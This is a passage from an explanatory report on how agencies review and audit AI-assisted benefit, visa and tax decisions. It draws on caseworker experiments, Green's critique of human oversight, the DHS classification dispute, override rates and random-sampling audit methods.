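Oregon also accepts sampling as sufficient review for repetitive work such as AI-assisted text recognition. Sampling would not meet the British test for the decisions left unchecked. An agency should be careful about which tasks it treats as repetitive, because even a text recognition error, such as a misread wage, can cause a refusal.

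### The Los Angeles experiment

An official can do everything the law requires and still accept a wrong output. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) measured how often people who know the field accept wrong outputs. They wrote 770 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The topics came from mistakes that government quality checks had found in real cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

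Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles each answered 45 questions drawn from 89 of the 770. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to work without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers controlled the chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53% to 100%, by picking the right and wrong suggestions in advance.

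Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. Suggestions raised this by 8 percentage points when they were 53% to 73% accurate, by 24 points when they were 80% to 93% accurate, and by 27 points when they were 96% to 100% accurate. Even caseworkers with the most accurate suggestions got only 76% right, although copying every suggestion would have given them at least 96%.

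To isolate the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of suggestions that would have to be right for caseworkers to do better with them than without them.

| Difficulty | Questions | Accuracy with no suggestion | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Break-even share |
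|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |
| All | 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% | 36% |

On easy questions, caseworkers break even with the chatbot when a share q of its suggestions is correct, where 85q + 30(1 − q) = 75. The unrounded figures give about 81%, a rough estimate because it comes from only four questions. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on questions that caseworkers could usually answer alone. Caseworkers had little accuracy to lose on hard questions, so even a poor chatbot would have helped there.

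The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy as they perceived it and its actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality.

An official reviewing a real claim would probably do better than the caseworkers did in this test. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use outside tools, there was no file to check, and experts had chosen the most plausible wrong suggestions available. The caseworkers also cover many programmes, and 37% of them failed a demanding attention check midway through.

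Still, the result casts doubt on the invented agency's assumption that officials get only 2% of reviewed cases wrong, which led to its threshold of 0.93. If they got 24% wrong, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did with the best suggestions, the same formula would give a threshold of 1 − 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.71. The agency would then have automatically issued the warehouse worker's refusal, which scored 0.72. An agency should measure its officials' error rate before it sets a threshold, because a review by someone who is often wrong may not prevent enough errors to justify the effort.

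### Output first or judgment first

If the software's proposal appears at the top of the screen, an official who reads "refuse" there may go through the file looking for reasons to refuse. This placement would be the simplest in most case systems, and it lets the official start with the likely answer and concentrate on checking it.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites two studies in which people worked better with an algorithm when they made a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The Los Angeles experiment did not test this order, since caseworkers saw a suggestion together with the question or not at all. But its results suggest that the order is likely to matter for flagged cases, because their outputs are less reliable than most and many of them are easy for a person with the right document. If about 80% of the outputs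 in the queue are right, showing them first on easy cases would do roughly as much harm as good.

If the official judges the case before seeing the software's output, agreement between the two is also stronger evidence that the decision is right. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, an official working alone is right in 75% of flagged cases, the software is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of cases and both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5%. They therefore agree in 65% of cases, and 60 out of 65, or 92%, of those decisions are right. The official can spend extra time on the other 35%. An official who sees the output first and tends to go along with it will agree with it more often, but that agreement will be weaker evidence.

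The official's mistakes and the software's are usually related. For example, both may rely on a tax record that still lists a job the claimant has left, and so agree on the wrong answer. Forming a first view also takes the official time, and on a difficult point of law that view may be little better than a guess.

The best order therefore depends on the case. If the answer is in documents the official can read, as with the cook's bank statements, the agency should hold back the output at first. It can still display a neutral reason for the flag, such as "regular payments from a private person", to direct attention to the problem without suggesting an answer. If the case involves a complicated calculation or an obscure rule, showing the output at once, with a link to the rule, makes more sense. Gosciak and colleagues also suggest quoting the policy text so that caseworkers can verify an answer,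 but they had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy.

### The Colorado trial

Software can also help officials find missing facts. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool the researchers built with the Colorado agency that pays unemployment insurance. When a worker has quit a job, the right to benefits depends on the reason, so an adjudicator often has to send more questions to the worker or the employer. The tool suggests topics from the file and drafts the questions, which the adjudicator can edit.

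Eight adjudicators tested the tool on past claims. Each alternated weeks with and without it, starting with one or the other at random, and together they produced 788 drafts. Six members of the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool made little difference on average. Adjudicators finished only 4 seconds faster with it, and the reviewers showed no clear preference for the drafts written with its help, though these were longer, with 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and half believed it saved time.

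The software looked much better against the questions that the agency had sent in the past. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the historical questions in 31%. With only 90 comparisons, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the historical ones, by 56% to 26%. An agency that compared the software only with old records could have credited it with an improvement that its staff also achieved without it.

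Magesh and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The adjudicators who took part may have been more skilled than average, they had no backlog to clear, and they may have taken more care because they were in a study. Any of these could also make a new review procedure look successful. To test whether judgment-first review works, the invented agency should randomly assign claims to the old and new procedures during the same weeks. People who do not know which procedure was used should then check the decisions. Comparing this year's error rate with last year's, or asking officials whether they like the new screen, would not be enough.

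The tool's effect also varied between adjudicators, which the averages don't show. Two of them said it often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Their drafts had been weaker than their colleagues' without the tool but were as good with it. Two people are too few to generalize from, but new staff may well benefit more than experienced ones.

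Adjudicators in the trial showed little sign of simply accepting what the software wrote. They used 22% of its drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals. However, the trial measured the quality of questions and did not follow claims through to a final decision. The drafts also contained no planted errors, so the results do not show how many errors adjudicators would catch.

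### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise an official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can provide oversight that research suggests they mostly cannot.

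People follow wrong advice from machines even when other evidence contradicts it, and training reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it. Police in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the recommendations of risk assessment software, but frequently to detain people the software recommended releasing. Explanations of an output can make matters worse by increasing people's trust in it even when it is wrong.

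Green's second objection is that a promise of human review reassures the public, so an agency can introduce software that it would not dare to use without that review. When something goes wrong, the agency can then blame the official who signed off. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using software that needs frequent overrides to be acceptable. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to publish evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain approval after a public review.

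There is also evidence that reviewers can catch errors. The best-known example is a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score and staff decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They also had information from the call itself, which probably helped them notice the errors.

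Green acknowledges this study but gives more weight to the contrary research. The results may differ because hotline staff in Allegheny County had a second source of information, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles had only their memory of the rules. The official in the cook's case is more like the hotline staff, since a phone call and a loan agreement can settle the question.

Flagging by confidence score also avoids part of Green's objection. Green describes people who have to supervise software that is generally better than they are. The flagged cases are those where the software is least reliable, so an official has a better chance of improving on it. This advantage disappears if the scores are badly calibrated or the official has only two minutes per case. Green's political objection applies even to a well-run queue, because unflagged cases still go through without review.

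### The Homeland Security dispute

An agency can use human review to justify lighter rules, as a dispute in the United States shows. Under the White House memorandum M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses, including many in law enforcement, are high-impact, but an agency can determine that a particular use is not. The agency then does not have to follow the minimum practices for that use, such as impact assessments and a way to appeal.

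According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) January inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from documents such as warrants and gives immigration officers leads on people to find. DHS gave two reasons for this determination in its entry for ELITE: the output consists only of addresses, and officers "review and validate" it before acting.

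In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, rejects this defence. Froude argues that people cannot set aside an output once they have seen it, and that the software has already chosen what to show them. Froude's clearest example is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects a person. DHS says the tower only alerts agents, but they cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

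The inventory labels Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by face or fingerprint, as high-impact, so Froude goes too far in writing that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools that way. Froude's main argument is still sound, because ELITE's address may remain the main reason officers knock on a door even if an officer compares it with the warrant and corrects a misreading. The definition also refers to "a" principal basis. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, noted of the same phrase in earlier rules that the output need only be an important factor in the decision, not the predominant one.

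Reclassifying a tool can also reduce the information available to the public. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July the Department of Homeland Security moved a border agency's identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category. The department gave no reason and deleted the previously published information on safeguards. For another tool, which searches visa records, it gave the reason that the output was not a principal basis for any decision.

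The department could use data from a review log to support its claim that officers review leads independently. That claim would be more credible if officers checked each of ELITE's leads against other records and rejected a third of them than if they accepted nearly every lead within seconds. These figures would still need careful interpretation.

### What override rates and review times reveal

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that officials change. A very low rate can mean that officials are rubber-stamping outputs or that the software is usually right. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the British regulator's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Green reads later guidance as requiring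 reviewers to disagree routinely. That would be a bad target because officials could meet it by changing correct decisions.

Calibrated scores are a better benchmark. If three officials each review 1,000 flagged claims with an average score of 0.80, about 200 of the outputs in each group are wrong. Because the only outcomes are award and refusal, overriding an output corrects it if it was wrong and creates a mistake if it was right.

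| Official | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs changed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 |
| Nearly always agrees | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Overrides at random | 200 | 40 | 160 | 320 |

The second official overrides only 2% of outputs. With about 200 wrong outputs and only 20 overrides, at least 180 mistakes must have gone through. The first and third officials both override 20% of outputs, but the third leaves more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. A low override rate can therefore prove that officials are missing errors, provided the scores are well calibrated, but a high rate does not prove that they are finding them.

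The override rate is more useful when broken down by score. Officials should override a much larger share of outputs scored 0.55 than of outputs scored 0.88. If the rates are about the same, the officials are probably not responding to the quality of the output. The Los Angeles caseworkers showed this pattern. They reported disagreeing with about 30% of suggestions, which would look like independent judgment in a log, but they disagreed about as often with good chatbots as with bad ones.

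Review times are useful mainly at the extremes. A few seconds is too short to read a long file, but a review that took 40 minutes may have included a phone call or a lunch break. An agency can learn very little about the software's influence from moderate times. In a Los Angeles test, the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, although the suggestions changed many of the answers. Times also fell as the test went on, so an agency should check whether officials make more mistakes late in the day.

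The preliminary view gives more direct evidence. If the official first entered "award", then saw the proposed refusal and switched to it, the log contains both answers. The official may have had a good reason to switch, such as a rule they had forgotten. But if a second official rechecks 100 such changes and finds 60 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the agency knows that showing the proposed decision is leading officials into errors.

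An agency can also test its reviewers as the Los Angeles researchers did. It could take 100 old claims whose correct outcome it knows, attach a wrong output to each, and mix them into the queue, while blocking any letter or payment. If officials correct only 55, reviews would miss nearly half of such errors. The agency should tell staff that test cases exist, but not which ones, and should use the results to improve the procedure, not to discipline individuals. In its 2019 post, the ICO stressed that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

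## How periodic audits sample decisions and estimate error

Planted test cases measure how well officials review the queue, but the queue holds only a tenth of the hypothetical agency's decisions. To find out how often the software is wrong overall, the agency also has to audit cases from outside the queue.

### Why auditing the queue is not enough

An audit can't estimate the error rate in unflagged decisions by counting the mistakes that officials already find in flagged cases, although that would take the least work. Suppose officials find that 15% of flagged outputs are wrong. If 0.1% of the 90,000 unflagged decisions are also wrong, 90 people a year get a wrong decision that no official has seen. If 5% are wrong, 4,500 people do. The error rate in flagged cases would be 15% in both situations.

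Appeals don't fill this gap. Few people appeal against an award that is too generous, and an applicant refused with a confidence score of 0.97 has no particular reason to suspect a mistake.

The agency therefore has to pick unflagged cases at random. One simple method is systematic sampling. To select 400 of the 90,000 cases, an auditor lists them in chronological order, draws a random starting number between 1 and 225, and takes every 225th case from there. American states sample unemployment claims this way. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B*, the federal government supplies the software and the random starting numbers, which leaves state staff little room to influence the selection.

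### An audit of 600 cases

Suppose the invented agency audits 400 unflagged and 200 flagged cases from one year and compares the software's output in each case with the right answer.

| Group | Cases a year | Audited | Wrong outputs found | Rate | Estimated wrong outputs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 90,000 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 1,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 600 | 38 | 3.3% | 3,300 |

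The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the caseload: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%. Dividing the 38 wrong outputs by the 600 audited cases gives 6.3%, which overstates the error rate because flagged cases make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the caseload.

Official statistics can also combine error rates incorrectly. In the year to June 2023, American investigators found errors in 14.0% of audited unemployment payments where the claimant had answered their questionnaire, and in 25.0% where the claimant had not. The U.S. Department of Labor gives the total as 39.0%, the sum of the two rates, but its own counts, 3,751 cases with errors out of 23,311, give 16.1%.

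Officials correct most of the 1,500 wrong outputs in the queue, so the auditor should also check what the officials decided. If 4 of the 200 sampled flagged cases still ended in a wrong decision, the error rate is 2%, or about 200 wrong decisions a year. Another 1,800 come from cases that no official read, so an audit of the queue alone would miss nine tenths of the agency's roughly 2,000 wrong decisions a year.

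The same figures show whether flagging is worth doing. In a 2016 submission to the German parliament about tax software, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, argued that a risk system should pick out more faulty cases than random selection would, without bias against particular groups. The invented agency's flags meet the first condition, since a flagged output is 4.5 times as likely to be wrong as one picked at random from the whole caseload.

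### How precise the estimate is

A different random sample of 400 cases might have contained 5 errors, or 12. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Its lower end is the error rate at which a sample of 400 would contain 8 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would contain 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 8 errors in 400, the interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. The agency can therefore be fairly confident that it makes between 800 and 3,500 wrong unflagged decisions a year, but not that it makes exactly 1,800.

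Textbooks often approximate the interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the estimated error rate and n is the sample size. Here it gives 0.6% to 3.4%. Both ends are too low, as often happens when errors are rare, so an agency that published this interval would understate the highest plausible error rate.

The shortcut is good enough for planning. Solving it for n gives the sample needed for a chosen margin d:

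n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

If the agency expects an error rate of about 2% and wants a margin of one percentage point either way, it needs to sample 753 cases. It needs 3,012 for a margin of half a point, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. The size of the caseload has little effect on the number of cases needed. An agency with 9,000 unflagged decisions a year instead of 90,000 would still need about 695 cases for a margin of one point, so auditing takes up a much larger share of a small agency's time.

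An audit can find no errors even when some exist. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If all 400 unflagged cases had been right, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.75%, or 675 wrong decisions a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the agency would need about 3,000 audited cases with no errors.

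### Sampling by outcome, score and group

The 2% rate mixes wrong refusals with wrong awards, which usually do less harm. Suppose 22,500 of the unflagged decisions are refusals and 67,500 are awards. A simple random sample of 400 would contain only about 100 refusals. With stratified sampling, the auditor can instead draw 200 of each and weight the results afterwards.

Suppose the auditor finds that 10 of the sampled refusals (5%) and 2 of the sampled awards (1%) were wrong. The weighted error rate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%, the same as before. But the agency can now estimate that about 1,125 of its 1,800 errors are wrong refusals, although refusals are only a quarter of its decisions.

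The same method works for groups of people. If 5% of unflagged cases concern seasonal workers, a random sample of 400 includes about 20 such cases. Even if all 20 decisions were right, the rule of three would exclude only error rates above roughly 15%. An auditor who wants to know whether the software makes more errors in seasonal workers' cases has to deliberately sample a couple of hundred of those cases.

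Sampling by score lets the auditor review more cases from a part of the range that worries the agency, such as those just above the threshold. But staff can review only so many cases, so each extra division leaves fewer in each group. A sample of 600 cases split evenly across two outcomes, four score bands and three groups of claimants would have 25 cases in each of 24 cells, too few to learn much about any of them. The agency should choose the divisions before it draws the sample, because if it tries many of them afterwards, some will show large differences by chance.

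### Deciding the case again

The auditor needs a correct answer to compare with the system's output, and should work it out without seeing that output, to avoid the deference that the Los Angeles caseworkers showed.

The file should contain more than the data the software used, or the auditor may repeat the software's mistake. Payslips would show the holiday pay, but finding out that a job had ended might require a call to the employer.

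Auditors also make mistakes, which can greatly distort the estimated error rate when errors are rare. An auditor who gets 2% of cases wrong would report about 8 errors in 400 correct decisions, the same number as in the invented agency's audit. Every disagreement between the auditor and the software should therefore go to a second auditor, who sees both answers but not which one came from the software. The second auditor should also receive some cases where the first auditor and the software agreed, since both may have misread the same rule.

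The agency also has to define an error before it starts counting. A refusal may be right although the letter cites the wrong rule, or an award may be right except for its start date. The error rate can depend heavily on the definition. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief on federal audit data, reports that 97% of California's refusals of unemployment benefits for insufficient earnings in 2023 contained some error, but only 26% denied benefits to someone entitled to them. In most of the others, the agency had mishandled a required check of the person's more recent earnings, but that check would not have changed the result.

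### Checking the scores against the results

Once the auditor has the right answers, testing calibration takes little extra work. The auditor groups the audited cases by score, calculates how many wrong outputs the scores imply and compares that number with the errors found. Assume that all 200 flagged cases had scores below 0.90:

| Score | Audited | Average score | Wrong outputs implied | Wrong outputs found |
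|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 60 | 0.72 | 16.8 | 15 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 140 | 0.86 | 19.6 | 15 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 100 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 0.97 and above | 300 | 0.995 | 1.5 | 6 |

The row with the highest scores contains six errors, four times as many as the scores imply. If the scores were well calibrated, six or more would turn up there in fewer than one audit in 200. Chance could easily explain the differences in the first three rows. It could also explain the difference in the total for unflagged cases, where the scores imply 6.5 errors and the auditor found 8.

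In both unflagged bands, 2% of outputs were wrong, so an output with a score of 0.99 seemed no safer than one with a score of 0.93, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would send another 22,500 cases a year to officials, cost £450,000, and catch at most about 450 of the 1,800 errors. The other 1,350 have scores that no practical threshold would flag. The agency would do better to find out what those cases have in common and write a rule for them.

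### ACC's check of accepted claims

Staff at ACC, New Zealand's injury insurer, check the automatically accepted claims that score just above the acceptance threshold, rather than a random sample. Under the procedure, which ACC last edited in February 2023, they confirm that each claim meets the criteria for cover before the claimant receives a letter. A specialist investigates any claim that looks doubtful.

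Checking the accepted claims that scored closest to the threshold is a sensible way to test whether the threshold is in the right place, since a lower one would mean accepting even more doubtful claims. ACC described the check as probably temporary, ending once it was confident in the threshold. The results cannot show how often the service is wrong overall. In ACC's test before launch, it later declined 1.5% of the diagnoses in the lowest published score band but only 0.35% across all four bands, so a check of the lowest band alone would have overstated the rate about fourfold and missed any errors in the higher bands.

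Staff know the software has accepted the claim, so they don't decide it afresh. They compare it only with the information entered at registration, and may do so before the original claim form is available, so they would miss a typing error that turned a bruise into a fracture. The procedure doesn't include the number of claims staff check or the results.

### Canada's check of visa approvals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, comes closer to a proper audit. Since 2018 it has used software to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. The software first removes complicated cases using rules that officers wrote, then sorts the rest into three tiers using rules from machine learning. In the simplest tier, it approves the applicant's eligibility, which includes whether the person is likely to leave on time. The software cannot refuse anyone, and an officer still checks these applicants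 for security and criminal concerns and makes the final decision.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), a working paper that draws on interviews with officials, reports that 10% of the applications in the simplest tier go to officers every day. The officers decide eligibility themselves without knowing that the software has already approved it. From the launch until 19 February 2020, the officers and the software agreed in 99% of cases, which was the department's target. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) confirms that some of the approvals get a full human review, but does not give the share or the results.

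The blind comparison is the best feature of this design, and it matters because officers are told not to reopen eligibility in the other 90% of these cases unless new information comes up. Nalbandian worries that this instruction encourages officers to assume the software's approvals are correct. If they do, the daily sample is the main protection against wrong approvals.

The 99% agreement rate is hard to interpret without the number of cases. One disagreement in 100 cases is compatible with a true disagreement rate above 5%, while 100 in 10,000 would put it close to 1%. The figure also measures agreement rather than accuracy. Since these are the simplest applications, officers might approve nearly all of them whatever the software did, and some of the 1% may be officers' own mistakes. IRCC could settle this by having two officers review some of the same applications and counting how often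 they disagree.

The check covers approvals only. If the software wrongly puts a simple application in the most complex tier, the applicant waits longer and the officer may expect a problem. IRCC has recognised this risk for similar software that sorts work permit applications using only rules written by staff. According to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, officers see how the tool sorted each application, and the department trains them not to let this influence their decisions. The quality check for those permits also tests whether officers would reach the same positive result. To find out whether the sorting influences refusals, the department could hide it from officers in a random share of cases and compare the refusal rates.

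### Random audits in American unemployment insurance

The United States has audited random samples of unemployment insurance decisions for decades. It runs two separate audits and publishes the results. Officials, rather than machine learning systems, make most of these decisions, but the audit methods would work for either.

The first review grades the quality of decisions every quarter. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation as Due Process* that reviewers take 100 decisions from each large state and at least 60 from each small one. Half concern why the person lost the job, and half concern other conditions, such as looking for work. Each decision starts with 100 points and loses some for missing facts, misapplied law or poor written reasons. A decision passes if it scores at least 95, and a state's performance is acceptable if 75% of its decisions pass. Between 2010 and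 2019, states reached that level only 52% of the time, and New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania reached it less than 5% of the time.

A pass rate from 60 cases is imprecise. A state where 75% of all decisions should pass could easily score between 64% and 86% in a given quarter, so one bad result is weak evidence of a problem. Sampling error is unlikely to explain three states failing almost every time for ten years.

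The second audit, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, checks whether the result was right. Every week, states draw random samples of payments and of three kinds of refusal: for too little past earnings, for the way the job ended, and for other reasons. Each year, the samples include at least 360 payments in each of the ten states with the smallest caseloads and 480 in each of the others, plus 150 refusals of each kind. Before 1997, annual payment samples ranged from 400 to 1,800 per state, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*.

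Investigators verify the facts again by contacting claimants, former employers and others, such as doctors or unions, rather than just rereading the file. When reviewing a refusal, they examine only the reason the agency gave. For example, if the agency refused someone for not looking for work, investigators do not check whether the person had earned enough to qualify.

The refusals are the more revealing half. In 2023, 11.3% of refusals for too little earnings were improper, meaning that the person was entitled to benefits under the law and the facts. O'Rourke breaks this figure down by what the agency had done before the audit:

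| What the agency did after the first refusal | Share of these refusals | Improper |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recalculate earnings | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| Recalculated, including a different earnings period | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| Recalculated, without a different earnings period | 7.2% | 56.1% |
| Other | 0.2% | 7.8% |

Multiplying each share by its rate and adding the results gives 11.3% again. The third row accounts for only 7% of the refusals but more than a third of the improper ones. An agency could not see this from the overall rate, and it can start by examining the refusals in that row.

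State figures are much less certain. Georgia's rate was 34.8%, from a sample of 146. The shortcut formula gives an interval of roughly 27% to 43%, so Georgia was clearly worse than the country as a whole. But one year's data isn't enough to tell whether a later rate of 30% was an improvement.

In the 2023 audits of refused benefit claims, investigators had no interview or questionnaire from the claimant in 57% of refusals for too little earnings and 49% of refusals over how the job ended. The U.S. Department of Labor considers the agency's records and other witnesses sufficient in these cases. That is plausible for wages, which employers report, but harder to accept when the question is why someone quit, because an audit without the claimant's account may repeat the original mistake.

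In most years since 2011, the national rate of each kind of improper refusal has been between 10% and 15%. These audits are probably the most thorough random checks of benefit decisions anywhere, yet the error rates they measure have hardly fallen in more than a decade.

### Germany's legal duty to select tax cases at random

German tax offices use risk software to decide which income tax returns an official will examine. If the software finds nothing worth checking, it can issue the assessment without an official reading the return. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code has set conditions for such systems since a 2016 reform. According to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), the system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine comprehensively, and the authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.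 These requirements are much more specific than most rules on automated decisions, though the law does not specify how many cases are enough.

The Rechnungshof is the audit court of Rhineland-Palatinate, a state with more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year. The state's tax administration initially selected 3% of assessments at random. From the 2018 tax year, it lowered the share to 2%, the level in other states. That is still about 26,000 cases a year, far more than any of the formulas above would require.

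The court's auditors examined how four tax offices handled these cases. Of 488 randomly selected assessments, 293, or 60%, had defects. Officials had set the tax too low by a net total of about 175,000 euros and had not adequately checked a further 2.1 million euros of income and deductions. They had tried to establish facts beyond the return in only one case in five, and often had not checked even the distance between home and work. Officials examined random cases no more thoroughly than cases the software had flagged for a check of just one item. Audit courts in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar findings.

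The 60% is the share of supposedly comprehensive examinations that were inadequate, not the error rate of the tax software. It includes cases where the official failed to clarify something that might have turned out to be correct. Inadequate examinations matter because working groups of the federal and state governments use the random cases to adjust the risk rules for the whole country. If officials find only half of the errors in a random sample, the software's true error rate of 4% will look like 2%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

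The court blamed vague instructions, since no national rule explained what a comprehensive examination involves. It recommended that officials examine every item regardless of the amount, request the necessary documents, stop accepting entries only because they seem plausible, and record their reasoning. The tax administration answered that most of the cases predated new training and that officials had since begun to change more of the returns in the random sample. For an agency planning its first audit, this suggests that 400 careful re-decisions are more useful than 26,000 hurried ones.

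### What a random sample revealed about Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to investigate. The agency was looking for students who collected the higher grant for living away from home while they lived with their parents. The profile gave higher risk scores to younger students, students in vocational education, and students who lived close to their parents.

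Investigations that follow such a profile seem to confirm it. Suppose 5% of vocational students and 5% of university students misuse the grant, and the profile directs 900 of 1,000 investigations at vocational students. Investigators will catch 45 vocational students and 5 university students. Anyone who looks only at the list of caught students will conclude that vocational students cheat nine times as much, and a model trained on that list would select even more of them.

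DUO had also investigated a random sample of students whom the profile had not chosen. Researchers could use this sample to see how often students of each kind misused the grant, and so test whether the profile's criteria were justified or biased. Someone still has to carry out such a test, and the profile was in use for eleven years. In 2024 the education minister apologised because the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The profile did not include origin, so reading its rules would not have been enough to measure this effect.

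### When to audit

American states draw their unemployment samples every week because claims are highly seasonal. For the hypothetical agency, 600 cases a year is about 8 unflagged and 4 flagged cases a week. Weekly samples spread the work evenly and catch problems that occur only at certain times, such as errors with income from Christmas jobs. The agency can combine the samples for a quarter or a year when it needs a precise error rate.

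Auditors also have to choose how long after a decision to sample it. American auditors wait two weeks before sampling benefit claims refused because the claimant earned too little, since wage records from other states may arrive late and turn a refusal into an award. If they sampled on the first day, they would count as errors many decisions that the agency was about to correct. If an agency waited a year, payslips might be lost and employers might have forgotten the details.

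Eight cases a week are too few to reveal a sudden failure. If a change in the income limit raised the error rate from 2% to 10% on 1 April, the agency would expect fewer than one wrong case in that week's sample. Some events should therefore trigger an extra audit at once:

- a change in the law or in the format of incoming data
- a new version of the model, the rules or a prompt
- a lower threshold
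- an unexplained jump in refusals, average scores or overrides
- several successful appeals with the same cause.

A sample of 100 unflagged decisions from the first days after the change would be enough for this purpose. Six or more wrong decisions would turn up less than 2% of the time at the old error rate and about 94% of the time at the new one. The agency should keep these results out of its yearly estimate because it did not choose those days at random.

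Audits tend to stop in emergencies, when they would be most useful. During the pandemic, American states received up to 33 times the normal number of unemployment claims, and the share of decisions that passed the quarterly quality review fell from over 80% to below 60%. There are no published figures on improper refusals for 2021, and the weekly samples leave out temporary programmes, including those Congress created for the pandemic. An agency should decide in advance what minimum audit will continue in an emergency, and include emergency programmes in the list it samples from.

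### Who should audit

The agency's own officials know the rules best, but they may be reluctant to find fault with colleagues or with software their managers chose. In most real examples, the audited organisation supplied its own auditors. Canada's immigration department, however, asked the National Research Council to assess its method before launch, and the council praised it highly. Nalbandian points out that the council is a government body, so the government was assessing itself.

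Ho and colleagues describe how outside testing of the telephone help line at the IRS, the US tax agency, led to a measure of accuracy that both the agency and its auditor accepted. In 1978 a congressional committee asked the government's audit office to test the line, and about 87% of the answers in the first test were correct. The audit office kept testing through the 1980s, and the IRS kept objecting that the test questions were not typical. In 1988 the IRS built its own system of test calls, and a year later the audit office confirmed that it was reliable.

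The outside auditor also prevented a hasty conclusion about new IRS software. In 1989 the IRS tried out a program that guided staff through the questions to ask taxpayers, and the first results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. The auditor found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to pay for more until the IRS had tested it further.

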